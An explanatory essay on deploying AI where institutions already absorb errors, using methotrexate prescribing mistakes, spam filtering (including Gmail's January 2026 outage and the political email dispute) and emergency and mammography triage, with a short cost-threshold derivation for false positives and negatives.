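# Deploying AI where institutions already know how to absorb its errors

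## What it means for an institution to absorb an error

Hospitals, courts, banks and postal services all make mistakes, and the people who run them know it. A busy pharmacy hands out some wrong medicines every year, and trial courts reach some wrong verdicts. These institutions keep working because people and procedures elsewhere in the process deal with many of these errors. Error absorption means noticing, containing, undoing, compensating for and learning from errors, so that the process as a whole stays acceptable.

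Nobody knows how to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that makes no mistakes. One proposal for using these systems safely is to put them where their mistakes would resemble the ones an institution already handles. For example, a mail filter that occasionally loses a letter could be used in a postal service that has always lost some. Judging the proposal requires knowing how institutions handle errors, and an ordinary prescription error illustrates most of the process.

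Doctors prescribe low doses of methotrexate once or twice a week for rheumatoid arthritis. Few medicines follow a weekly schedule, so clinicians and patients sometimes mistake it for a daily one, which can kill. *Call to Action* (Institute for Safe Medication Practices, 2018) describes an elderly man who took one 2.5 mg tablet twice a week and entered hospital with kidney failure. The admitting physician mistakenly recorded the drug as "twice daily" in his list of home medications and turned the entry into an active order. One pharmacist saw a daily order and asked only that the physician re-enter it on the hospital's chemotherapy template. An oncology pharmacist then talked to the patient, discovered the mistake and corrected the order to twice weekly. The man received a single correct tablet during his five-day stay.

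At that point the hospital seemed to have absorbed the error, but the oncology pharmacist had corrected only the order, not the home medication list. At discharge the physician carried the list forward, and a nursing facility gave the man methotrexate twice a day for more than a week. He returned to the hospital with a severe shortage of white blood cells and died there about a week later.

Absorbing an error involves five steps. Someone has to notice the error and contain it, which means keeping it from spreading to more people or records. The institution then undoes the effects where it can, compensates the people it has harmed, and learns enough to make a repeat less likely. In this case, the oncology pharmacist noticed the wrong order and undid it, but did not contain it, because a copy survived in a second record.

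### The five steps in older institutions

Noticing an error usually takes a second record or a second person. In double-entry bookkeeping, which Luca Pacioli described in print in 1494, a clerk writes every sum in two places and the two must agree. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) include it among fifty old checking mechanisms in *Who Can Say No?* and observe that many errors are noticed because the books stop balancing. The check misses some errors, though, because the books still balance if a clerk enters the same wrong figure on both sides.

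In *Safety Culture and Human Factors in Foreign Object Management in Surgery*, Cromie, Kay and colleagues (2025) describe how two nurses count the swabs and instruments together before an operation and again as the surgeon closes up, three or four counts in all. Both nurses must see each item, and one of them writes down the tally. Even so, estimates of how often a team leaves something inside a patient range from 1 in 1,000 procedures to 1 in 19,000, with little sign of a decline. Cromie and colleagues attribute the problem to how the count fits into the work. It runs alongside the surgery, no surgical step depends on it, and it may delay an operation that everyone wants to finish. *Lost and found* (Grassi, Focardi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that in most cases where an object was left behind, the staff had recorded the count as correct.

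Pharmacists give prescriptions a second check. At one Chinese hospital for women and children, they stopped more than 500 prescribing errors in three months, 76 of them severe, according to *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*. Software can help, but people can dismiss its warnings. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) reports that a patient died after a prescriber's office sent a prescription for methotrexate as a daily dose and the pharmacist bypassed the dispensing system's high-dose alert.

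To contain an error, an institution has to know where it has spread. In a product recall, for example, a carmaker has to find every car it sold with the faulty part and take it back. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a maker who cannot do this was not in control when it shipped the car. The hospital in the methotrexate case had no equivalent of a carmaker's sales register, and nobody searched for other places where "twice daily" might have ended up.

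Courts have the most formal way to undo an error. An appellate court can reverse a lower court's judgment or send the case back for another hearing, but only if someone appeals, and it cannot give back years already spent in prison. Surgeons can remove a sponge left inside a patient, and Grassi and colleagues report that the physical harm is usually mild and temporary. An overdose that has destroyed a patient's bone marrow may be impossible to reverse.

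When an error can't be fully undone, the institution has to compensate for some of the harm with money. Insurance spreads the cost of a rare loss over everyone who pays premiums, and a large institution can spread it across its own budget. Careggi University Hospital in Florence, which Grassi and colleagues studied, carries the whole risk itself. An in-house committee of doctors, lawyers, loss adjusters and the risk manager negotiates with claimants. Between January 2010 and May 2024, the hospital received 27 claims over objects left inside patients. The non-fatal ones cost it about €20,700 each on average, compared with €67,500 for its other malpractice claims. Patients were still less willing to settle directly with the hospital, and they filed criminal complaints in 12% of the non-fatal cases, compared with 6% among other claims of similar value. The sample is small, but Grassi and colleagues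 plausibly suggest that patients regard a forgotten sponge as a breach of trust, which a modest payment does not repair. Payment can also come late, since one claim from 2010 concerned a sponge left behind in 1981.

Learning has the weakest record of the five. After a patient died from taking methotrexate daily, an inquiry convened in England's National Health Service in 2000 made 28 recommendations, and a national safety alert followed in 2006. *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate* recounts this history and notes that similar incidents persisted across Europe until the European Medicines Agency issued its own guidance. In the United States, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices had written about the error in more than 60 newsletters by 2018. When 501 American hospitals then rated their own precautions with methotrexate, they averaged only half the possible score,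 the lowest result among the eleven high-risk medicines assessed. In Switzerland, Brühwiler, Gresch and Schwappach (2023) found in *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate* that 65 of 68 community pharmacies had no software alert for a daily dose. Most relied on instructions to staff, which the researchers consider a weak measure.

Institutions learn only from errors that somebody reports. In Florence, staff had reported fewer than half of the retained objects internally before the claims arrived. The Irish hospital that Cromie and colleagues studied had no practice of reporting near misses, which are errors caught before they reach the patient. El Hajj, Asiri and colleagues (2025), in *Medication errors in community pharmacies*, point out that the community pharmacy is often the last check before a patient takes a medicine, but may lack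 the formal reporting systems that hospitals have.

Older institutions are imperfect models. Enron's outside auditor approved the company's books and collapsed along with it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a general pattern in which people built such mechanisms, saw them fail, and rebuilt them in response. They also warn that their fifty examples are illustrations and do not prove that an arrangement from one field will work in another.

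### False positives, false negatives and the cost of each

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false positive is acting on a case that didn't need action, such as when a pharmacist holds up a correct prescription or a mail filter marks a legitimate message as spam. A false negative is failing to act on a case that needed action, such as when a pharmacist passes a lethal dose or a nurse sends an emergency patient home. "Positive" refers only to the decision to act and does not imply approval.

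For a given level of skill, a checker can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. How far to go in either direction depends on what each costs, and a short calculation gives the answer. Let p be the probability that a case calls for action. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, each counted as the extra cost over a correct decision. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the case alone is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

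(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

An institution can be right to produce many false positives on purpose. In an invented example, a pharmacist who suspects a wrong dose can telephone the prescriber. A needless call costs €10 in time and delay. A wrong dose that slips through costs €990 on average, because most do little damage and a few are disastrous. The pharmacist should therefore call whenever the chance of a wrong dose is above 10 / (10 + 990), or 1%. If that chance is 3%, calling has an expected cost of 0.97 × €10 = €9.70, and not calling has an expected cost of 0.03 × €990 = €29.70. Calling is the better choice even though 97 of every 100 such calls will be unnecessary.

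Error absorption affects the threshold through the two costs in the formula. Suppose a nurse on the ward reliably catches two thirds of the wrong doses that the pharmacist misses, at negligible expense. The average cost of a miss falls to €330, and the threshold rises to 10 / 340, or about 2.9%. The same 3% order is now barely worth a call. If the hospital later drops the nurse's check, the old 1% threshold is right again, but the pharmacist sees no sign of the change while reviewing orders.

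The rule has three limits. It needs a probability that matches how often such cases go wrong. It assumes that the loss from one error doesn't depend on how many others happen at the same time, which stops being true once the people who correct errors run out of time. It also adds together losses that fall on different people. The pharmacy pays for the phone call and the patient suffers the overdose, so a pharmacy that counted only its own losses would set the threshold too high.

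Both kinds of error can also be silent, meaning that they take effect without any signal that would prompt someone to check. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices describes a case in which an error passed several checks this way. A pharmacy technician taking a telephone prescription for metolazone, a diuretic, searched by the first three letters and the strength, and selected methotrexate. The computer did not flag the daily dosing, and the pharmacist did not notice the error. The patient's husband collected the medicine and had no questions, so the pharmacy gave no counselling. The patient took the tablets as the label directed and died less than a month later.

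*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) measures risk to an institution by the silent error rate rather than the total error rate. For example, suppose two systems are both right 91% of the time, but one flags every error before the decision takes effect and the other flags none. An institution has much more reason to trust the first. In the paper's own comparison of AI systems on institutional rulings, one system sent its wrong rulings to a human reviewer, while the two baseline systems let five and six wrong rulings through unflagged. These counts are small, and a flag helps only if the reviewer then spots the mistake, but the distinction is sound because a flagged error has at least reached the first of the five steps.

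### The proposal as an argument

A legacy error is one that the human or older technical process already made before anyone introduced AI. Absorption capacity is how many errors, of what kind and how fast, an institution can absorb before they pile up or do lasting harm. With these two terms the proposal becomes a short argument:

1. The institution already absorbs legacy errors of kind K at an acceptable cost.
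2. The AI system's errors are of kind K.
3. The AI system's errors stay within the institution's absorption capacity.

Therefore the deployment is tolerable.

If an institution can absorb an AI system's errors, those errors would leave it about as acceptable as it was before. The system could still be inaccurate, or no better than the alternatives.

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early deployment of this kind, a system at Amazon Pharmacy that turns a prescriber's note into clear directions for the patient. The team placed it at data entry, where technicians had always made typing and transcription errors, and pharmacists still verified the directions afterward. The system handed the job back to the technician when its output conflicted with a medication database or lacked a basic element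 such as the frequency. During the trial, near misses fell by 33%. This is encouraging, but a near miss is an error that a pharmacist caught, so the number would also fall if pharmacists caught a smaller share of errors.

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025), lists surgical counts, double-entry bookkeeping and appellate courts among the systems people have developed for correcting one another. They write that all of these systems can be applied to AI output to the extent that AI makes human-like mistakes. One of their examples is that casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Rotation does nothing about errors unrelated to fatigue. A United Nations University commentary that follows their essay closely explains that safeguards work because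 their designers built them around the ways humans typically fail.

Schneier and Sanders doubted that the language models of early 2025 met the condition, because they found the models' mistakes strange and hard to predict. They proposed research on making AI's mistakes more like people's and on new systems for correcting the mistakes that remain. The conditional claim does not depend on their view of those models, and one can apply it to any later system.

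The proposal is appealing because institutions don't have to wait for AI to be nearly perfect, a standard that no pharmacist or surgeon meets either. They can compare the system with actual human performance, which researchers can measure. Pais and colleagues, for example, cite an error rate of about 1.5% for dispensing in community pharmacies. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) states the underlying principle for groups of AI agents, whose collective results can be reliable even if some agents are wrong, as long as others can identify and correct the errors.

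An institution can check the first premise against its own history before it buys a system, using evidence that already exists or can be collected. It should treat that evidence with some suspicion, because incident reports miss many cases and the methotrexate record shows how long a profession can live with an error it has not really absorbed. The second and third premises are harder to check because they concern a system the institution has not yet used at scale. An AI system with a lower error rate than the technicians it assists can still fail the second premise if its errors are ones the pharmacist is not in the habit of looking for.

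An institution's capacity to absorb errors can also change after the system arrives, which complicates the third premise. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) treats the erosion of people's and institutions' means of detecting, contesting and correcting error as possibly the most consequential AI safety failure, and recommends that safety reviews assess whether each system strengthens or weakens those means. If staff start checking less because the machine is usually right, a deployment could satisfy the third premise on its first day and violate it a year later, even if its error rate stayed the same.

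## Spam filtering

People have used spam filters since the late 1990s. The filters sometimes let unwanted bulk mail through or mark legitimate messages as spam. Most people tolerate these errors, so spam filtering is a good first example of a job where software can err without doing much harm.

The filters also replaced a process that made mistakes. In the 1990s, people sorted through junk mail by hand or wrote their own sorting rules, which *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described as tedious and error-prone. The paper proposed software that would learn from the user's own mail instead.

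### From message to spam folder

The large email providers keep the details of their filters secret, but an early design shows the steps. The programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, started from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word occurred in both collections. If a word turns up b times per spam message and g times per legitimate message, its spam probability is roughly

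p = b / (b + 2g).

Graham doubled g on purpose, so that the filter would lean towards letting mail through, and kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99.

When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5. It multiplies the fifteen values of p to get a number A, multiplies the fifteen values of (1 − p) to get a number B, and gives the message the score

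A / (A + B).

In Graham's mail, "madam" had a spam probability of 0.99 and "shortest" about 0.047. A message containing only those two words would score 0.83. Graham counted only messages scoring above 0.9 as spam, so this one would reach the inbox.

Users correct a spam filter's mistakes. Graham wanted mail programs to have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Each click would add the message to the matching collection and retrain the filter by changing its word counts. He thought every user should have a separate filter. Large providers also pool their users' spam reports. California Insider's *Google Rebuffs FTC Complaint Regarding ‘Partisan’ Gmail Spam Filters* quotes a Google spokesperson who said Gmail's signals include whether an agency sends a high volume of mail that people often mark as spam. One recipient's report can therefore affect where another recipient's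 mail ends up.

### Why most of the errors are cheap

When a filter misses a spam message (a false negative), the recipient usually recognises and deletes it, which Graham estimates takes about a second. The main exception is a fraudulent message that the recipient believes, and spammers work hard to get those through. A legitimate message wrongly marked as spam (a false positive) stays intact in the spam folder, and the recipient can move it back with a click.

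The two errors are still not equally harmful. Graham judged that for most users, missing a legitimate email is about ten times as bad as receiving spam. A threshold of 0.9 fits that judgment well, because under the rule p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) it is correct when a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative. Sahami and colleagues set their filter to classify a message as junk only when the probability was above 99.9%, which implies a ratio of 999 to 1. If deleting a spam message takes a second, that ratio makes misfiling a legitimate email as bad as losing about 17 minutes of the user's time.

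These ratios only roughly describe how the filters behaved. Sahami and colleagues doubted that their method produced very accurate probabilities, though they found the threshold reasonable in practice. Graham noticed that moving the threshold made little difference, because few messages scored near the middle.

Sahami and colleagues also tried their filter on one person's incoming mail for a week, after training it on 2,593 messages from the previous year. Of the 222 new messages, 45 were junk, and the filter caught 36 of them. It also marked 3 of the 177 legitimate messages as junk. The researchers read those three to see what the user would have lost. One was junk mail that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam". The other two were news stories about hype in the search engine business, and neither mattered much to the user. The researchers concluded that such a filter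 was practical for commercial use.

They were right to consider how serious the errors were as well as how many there were. But a rare, serious error is unlikely to show up among three mistakes from a single week. Graham later reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages with no false positives, but his results are similarly limited because he tested the filter on his own mail.

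Reported false positive rates are hard to trust, because a misfiled email is counted only if someone finds it. Graham saw that improving the filter makes this problem worse, because users of a very good filter stop checking their spam folders and are less likely to find a real email there.

### The Gmail failure of January 2026

On Saturday, 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at a high rate for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) traces the failure to a temporary fault in one of the background components that analyse incoming messages. When such a component fails to respond, Gmail automatically tries again, in order to absorb brief faults. This time the repeated attempts generated so much traffic that they overwhelmed several systems for hours, including the ones that check for spam.

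The trouble began at 05:02 Pacific time, and automated monitoring alerted engineers ten minutes later. They added computing capacity, switched off some functions to free up more, and changed the retry rules so the system would make fewer attempts. Spam checking recovered by 09:55.

Mail kept arriving throughout, generally with delays of ten minutes or less, and Google reported no lost mail. Affected messages carried a banner warning that "Gmail hasn't scanned this message for spam, unverified senders, or harmful software." Some also lacked the usual labels for promotions and social media.

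Google let unscanned mail through, accepting more false negatives, which are usually the less harmful error. Holding every message until the scanners recovered would have kept spam out of the inbox but delayed urgent mail for hours. The banner marked the messages that needed care, and users could still recognise most spam themselves. The extra work was spread across users, each of whom had only part of one Saturday's mail to check.

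Google alerted its own engineers sooner than it informed the public. The first entry on its status page appeared at 08:34, about three and a half hours after the failure began. In its final report, Google promised to stop retries from overwhelming other systems and to drop less critical work first during an overload. The report does not include the number of people affected or the number of harmful messages that reached them, so the case for calling this a well-absorbed error depends partly on Google's own assessment.

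The failure was also easy to detect because the spam checks were returning errors and running slowly, and monitoring software can measure both. When a filter runs normally but puts a message in the wrong folder, no alarm goes off and no banner appears.

### When nobody knows that a letter is missing

A recipient can move a wrongly filtered email back to the inbox, but that doesn't undo a deadline missed in the meantime. Suppose a filter marks a job offer with a one-week deadline as spam. The applicant could open it with one click but doesn't know it exists, so the employer hears nothing and hires someone else. A court notice could go unread in the same way until the date for responding has passed.

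When a filter files a legitimate message as spam, the error is silent, and the spam folder gives little protection against it. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* that users open their spam folders very infrequently. The sender could phone the recipient, but usually has no idea that anything went wrong. If Gmail slows a bulk sender's mail because it lacks proper authentication, Google returns an error code that explains the problem, but the sender gets no such notice when Gmail accepts a message and then files it as spam. Google gives bulk senders a dashboard that shows, among other things, how often users report their mail as spam. It covers the sender's mail as a whole, so an employer cannot use it to find out what happened to one letter.

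The threshold doesn't give important messages extra protection either, because a filter of this kind estimates how likely a message is to be spam and applies the same threshold however important the message is to the recipient. Seventeen minutes may be a reasonable estimate of the harm from misfiling a newsletter, but it is far too low for a job offer. Important messages from strangers may even be at a disadvantage, since Sahami and colleagues treated a familiar sender as evidence that a message was legitimate, and a court or a new employer is often writing for the first time.

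### The dispute over political email

Political campaigns send enough email for researchers to compare how filters treat different senders, which they can't do from one lost job offer. In an early test with a single email address, The Markup (2020) found that Gmail put 63% of emails from presidential candidate Pete Buttigieg in the primary inbox and more than 90% of those from Bernie Sanders in the promotions tab.

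Iqbal and colleagues, at North Carolina State University, ran a much larger study during the 2020 election. They opened 102 new accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed them up for emails from presidential, Senate and House candidates, and collected more than 318,000 messages in five months. In accounts the researchers left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones as spam. Outlook marked more of the Democratic emails as spam, 95.8% compared with 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democrats.

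Every account had asked for this mail, so by that standard the filters were producing a huge number of false positives. But many real subscribers come to regard campaign email as spam, and Google defines spam as whatever the user doesn't want. Sending the same message to the spam folder can therefore be correct for one person and an error for another.

The gap largely persisted when the researchers compared emails of similar length, format or topic. They could not account for how each campaign built its mailing list, which also affects a sender's reputation. They saw no reason to think the providers intended a bias, and suggested the filters might have learned it from voters who marked campaign mail as spam.

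User correction worked well only on Gmail, and it required someone to open the spam folder. Moving everything in Gmail's spam folder to the inbox every five days reduced the share of Republican mail going to spam from 67.6% to about 5%, and the Democratic share to zero. Doing the same on Outlook and Yahoo had only a marginal effect, and reading the emails changed little on any service.

The Republican National Committee sued Google in October 2022, accusing it of suppressing the party's emails before the midterm elections. Google denied the allegation (Liedtke, 2022). A federal judge later dismissed the case as speculation, unsupported by facts pointing to bad faith. The Federal Election Commission rejected a related complaint in January 2023. According to *FTC claims Gmail filtering Republican emails threatens “American freedoms”*, the commission noted that the North Carolina study made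 no findings about why Gmail treated the parties differently.

The argument returned in 2025, when a Republican consulting firm said that Gmail was flagging emails with links to WinRed, the party's donation platform, while letting through emails with links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, Federal Trade Commission chair Ferguson (2025) warned Google's parent company that such treatment might break consumer protection law. Google answered that its filters apply the same signals to all senders.

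Spam specialists gave Krebs on Security (2025) a less political explanation, based on their spamtraps, which are addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. In the last week of July 2025, WinRed's emails hit one company's traps nearly four times as often as ActBlue's. Senders who keep hitting spamtraps usually end up on blocklists that many email providers share. SURBL, a Dutch firm that maintains one of these lists, had flagged WinRed and agreed on 20 August to remove it. By mid-September Google had stopped using SURBL's data, according to a New York Post story that Horton (2025) reposted.

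The spamtrap evidence makes a partisan motive unlikely, but it doesn't show that every blocked message should have been blocked. Many campaigns collect donations through WinRed, so a warning against its links also affects email that careful campaigns send to willing supporters. WinRed says that Republican staff repeatedly moved their candidates' emails back to the inbox and that Gmail kept filtering them. If so, this method of correcting the filter, which worked in the 2020 experiment, was not working here.

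A July 2026 study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimated that filtering by Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million, in two periods of 2025 (Barrabi, 2026, *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*). That is more than $800 per missing donation, so the total depends heavily on how the researchers valued each one. Even if the loss were much smaller, it would be hard to describe the filtered emails as harmlessly delayed.

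The second of those periods ran from 30 June, when the consultants first alerted Google, to 15 September. Engineers learned of the January 2026 failure in ten minutes, whereas this problem lasted eleven weeks after a complaint and ended after press coverage and a regulator's letter. Buzzetti argues in *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* that even if the filters were reacting properly to sender behaviour, a few companies hold great power over political communication and answer to nobody for it. The practical weakness for error absorption is that senders have no dependable way to appeal, and most cannot get a newspaper to ask questions as a national fundraising platform could.

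In August 2026 Google announced a standing programme for political senders, which began on 8 September. It resembles a pilot that ran from September 2022 to January 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Under the terms described in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026), campaigns must register with an election authority, pass identity checks, and have no more than 0.3% of their emails marked as spam by users over any 14 days. In return, their mail goes to the inbox as long as it follows Google's policies.

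The programme accepts more false negatives to reduce false positives, as Gmail did when it let unscanned mail through in January. Recipients can simply delete unwanted appeals, but there may be many of them. *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes a Democratic strategist who complained that Google had created a "VIP lane for campaigns", and reports that Republican officials welcomed the change. Spam Resource (2026), a site for email specialists, considered the requirements sound on paper but worried that Google might enforce them loosely. The complaint limit at least gives Google a measure to monitor and a reason to remove a sender. The programme does not help the employer or the court clerk, who are not political senders and may never learn that their letter went to spam.

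## Medical triage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. When more people arrive at an emergency department than the staff can treat at once, a nurse spends a few minutes with each and decides who goes first. Nurses work quickly and with little information, so some of these decisions are wrong. Undertriage (a false negative) is rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage (a false positive) is rating them as more urgent. Surgeons have published targets for how much of each error they will tolerate.

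### Targets and actual error rates

The targets come from trauma care, where a hospital must decide whether to call a full trauma team for an injured patient. The American College of Surgeons recommends keeping undertriage below 5% and overtriage within 25–35%. It tightened these limits in 2014 from 5–10% and 30–50%, respectively, according to Braken, Amsler and Gross (2018) in *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU*.

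The two percentages are shares of different groups of patients. Undertriage is the share of severely injured patients who did not get the trauma team. Overtriage is the share of the team's patients who did not have severe injuries. A hospital can therefore meet both targets even if a third of its call-outs are unnecessary. This is reasonable because missing an injury that could kill a patient is worse than wasting staff time on a needless call-out.

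Many hospitals do worse. At the Swiss trauma centre that Braken and colleagues studied, the trauma team treated 1,378 patients in three years, and only 326 of them had severe injuries, an overtriage rate of 76.3%. Staff did not call the team for another 80 severely injured patients, an undertriage rate of 19.7%. The hospital had a written list of reasons to call the team, and 72 of those 80 patients met at least one of them. If staff had followed the list every time, undertriage would have been 2%. Seven of the 80 died, though the study cannot show whether the trauma team would have saved them.

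The researchers also calculated that if the hospital had removed one item from the list, having been a passenger in a serious car or truck crash, it would have avoided 257 unnecessary call-outs and missed 8 more severely injured patients. That is about 32 false positives avoided for each extra false negative, so the change makes sense only if a miss is less than 32 times as bad as a needless call-out. How bad a miss is depends largely on how soon the ordinary emergency staff would notice that the patient needed more help.

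The largest measurement for emergency departments in general is *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which covers 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses rated each patient from I (most urgent) to V on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale that more than 70% of American emergency departments use. The researchers compared each rating with the care the patient went on to need. By that standard, the nurses rated 32.2% of visits wrongly, undertriaging 3.3% and overtriaging 28.9%.

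The 3.3% is a share of all visits, and most visits are not emergencies. A fairer comparison with the surgeons' 5% uses only the patients who turned out to need critical treatment. Nurses gave 65.9% of them one of the top two ratings and rated the rest too low. Some patients with septic shock received a middle rating, and some with strokes that needed urgent clot-dissolving drugs received an even lower one.

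These figures somewhat overstate the nurses' errors, because the researchers judged the ratings knowing what happened later. Some patients also got worse after a rating that was right at the time. Sax and colleagues suspect that about two thirds of the undertriage had limited clinical importance. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals, and Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than white patients after adjustment for other differences. A newer version of the scale, with more guidance on bias, has since replaced the one these hospitals used.

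### What happens after a wrong rating

Rating a hospital patient's urgency too low usually delays care rather than preventing it. The patient waits near staff, a nurse can reassess anyone who looks worse, and a clinician eventually examines everyone who stays, so many triage errors delay care by only minutes.

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, measured those minutes. They studied 5,929 patients at the same 21 hospitals who had bleeding around the brain, a tear in the aorta (the body's main artery) or a major heart attack. Nurses had undertriaged 36.7% of them. This is a strict count that includes many patients with the second-highest rating, but one in five patients had a middle rating or lower. For the first two conditions, undertriage came with these delays, adjusted for other differences between patients:

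| Condition and step | Minutes from arrival, correct triage | Minutes from arrival, undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain: head scan ordered | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Bleeding around the brain: blood pressure drug ordered | 85.0 | 118.3 |
| Aortic tear: chest scan ordered | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| Aortic tear: beta-blocker ordered | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| Aortic tear: patient leaves the department | 295 | 359 |

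For heart attacks, the difference was less than a minute. All 21 departments have a rule that triage nurses quickly arrange an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for patients who might be having a heart attack. The typical patient had one ordered within five minutes, whatever their urgency rating. The rule works well because it does not depend on the nurse rating the urgency correctly.

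An aortic tear is harder to catch this way because fewer than half of the patients who had one complained of chest pain. Earlier studies estimated that a tear close to the heart kills 0.5% to 2% of patients for every hour after symptoms begin. An extra 64 minutes in the department is therefore a serious risk, and the hospitals only partly absorbed this error.

The study includes only patients whom the emergency department eventually diagnosed. It leaves out anyone who went home with the wrong diagnosis or left against medical advice. It therefore shows what happens to triage errors that the hospital catches in the end.

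Trauma systems correct some errors by transferring the patient. *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients* (Hasler, Rauer and colleagues, 2021) found that 26% of the 9,595 patients in a Swiss national register of serious injuries went first to a regional hospital and were then transferred to a major trauma centre. About 8% of the transferred patients died, compared with 14% of those who went straight to a trauma centre. The register covers only patients who reached a major centre and leaves out anyone who died in a regional hospital before a transfer, so the lower death rate does not show that going to a regional hospital first was harmless.

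### AI as an adviser to the triage nurse

An AI tool that advises triage nurses can use all these later checks. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. It uses information nurses already collect, such as age, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems, to estimate the patient's risk of needing intensive care or dying in hospital, of needing emergency surgery, and of needing admission. It converts these risks into a recommended triage level from 1 to 5 and displays its reasons within seconds. The nurse then decides and may choose another level.

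*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., 2025) compared about 175,000 visits in the 180 days before and after each department started using the AI triage tool. It reported that nurses identified 83.1% of the patients who needed critical care, up from 78.8%. The share of patients they put in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share in the middle level fell from 48.8% to 39.7%.

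By subtraction, the share of patients in the two most urgent levels fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. A department can catch more emergencies just by rating more patients as urgent, but these nurses caught more while rating fewer as urgent. They seem to have become better at distinguishing urgent patients from less urgent ones.

It is less certain how much of this the tool caused. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in the departments, such as more experienced nurses or a different mix of patients, and several employees of the tool's maker co-wrote the follow-up paper. Nurses' freedom to disagree with the tool protects patients only if they keep exercising that freedom, and clinicians can come to rely too heavily on AI and lose skill.

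When the tool and the nurse both rate a patient too low, the patient is still in the building. Many low-urgency patients go to a fast-track area where a clinician treats them quickly, so a patient wrongly rated low may be examined sooner than one with a middle rating. Levin and colleagues also found that the typical stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and they attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Shorter stays should reduce the delay a wrong rating causes. However, the departments used the saved time to handle 9.6% more visits with the same staff, so nurses are no freer to watch waiting patients.

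### AI that decides how many radiologists look

Breast screening programmes can use AI for another kind of triage. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a randomised trial with about 106,000 women, half had their scans read this way. For the other half, AI software assessed each scan and assigned it to one or two radiologists.

The full results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), show that radiologists working with the AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer (2026).

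Here the AI removes part of an existing check. If the software wrongly rates a scan as low risk, one radiologist examines it instead of two. If that radiologist also misses the cancer, the woman believes she is healthy until she notices symptoms or returns for her next screening.

The trial could count such errors because it tracked interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings. They were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced them, but there was no sign that removing the second reader had let more cancers through. The result is stronger evidence than the nurse study provides, because women were randomly assigned to the AI group. It also depends on a screening programme that keeps records and invites women back.

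### Triage by chatbot at home

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public, in January 2026. A few days later, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the product would tell people with emergencies to go to hospital.

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with test results and measurements and one with only symptoms and history. Three physicians agreed on the right level of urgency for each of the 60 descriptions. The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark, such as someone playing down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. This gave 16 variants of each description and 960 answers. The chatbot had to answer each message with one of four letters: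 A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now.

The chatbot undertriaged the patient in 33 of the 64 answers (52%) where the correct triage level was D. It overtriaged 65% of the cases in which the patient could safely stay at home, and 95% of such cases that came without test results.

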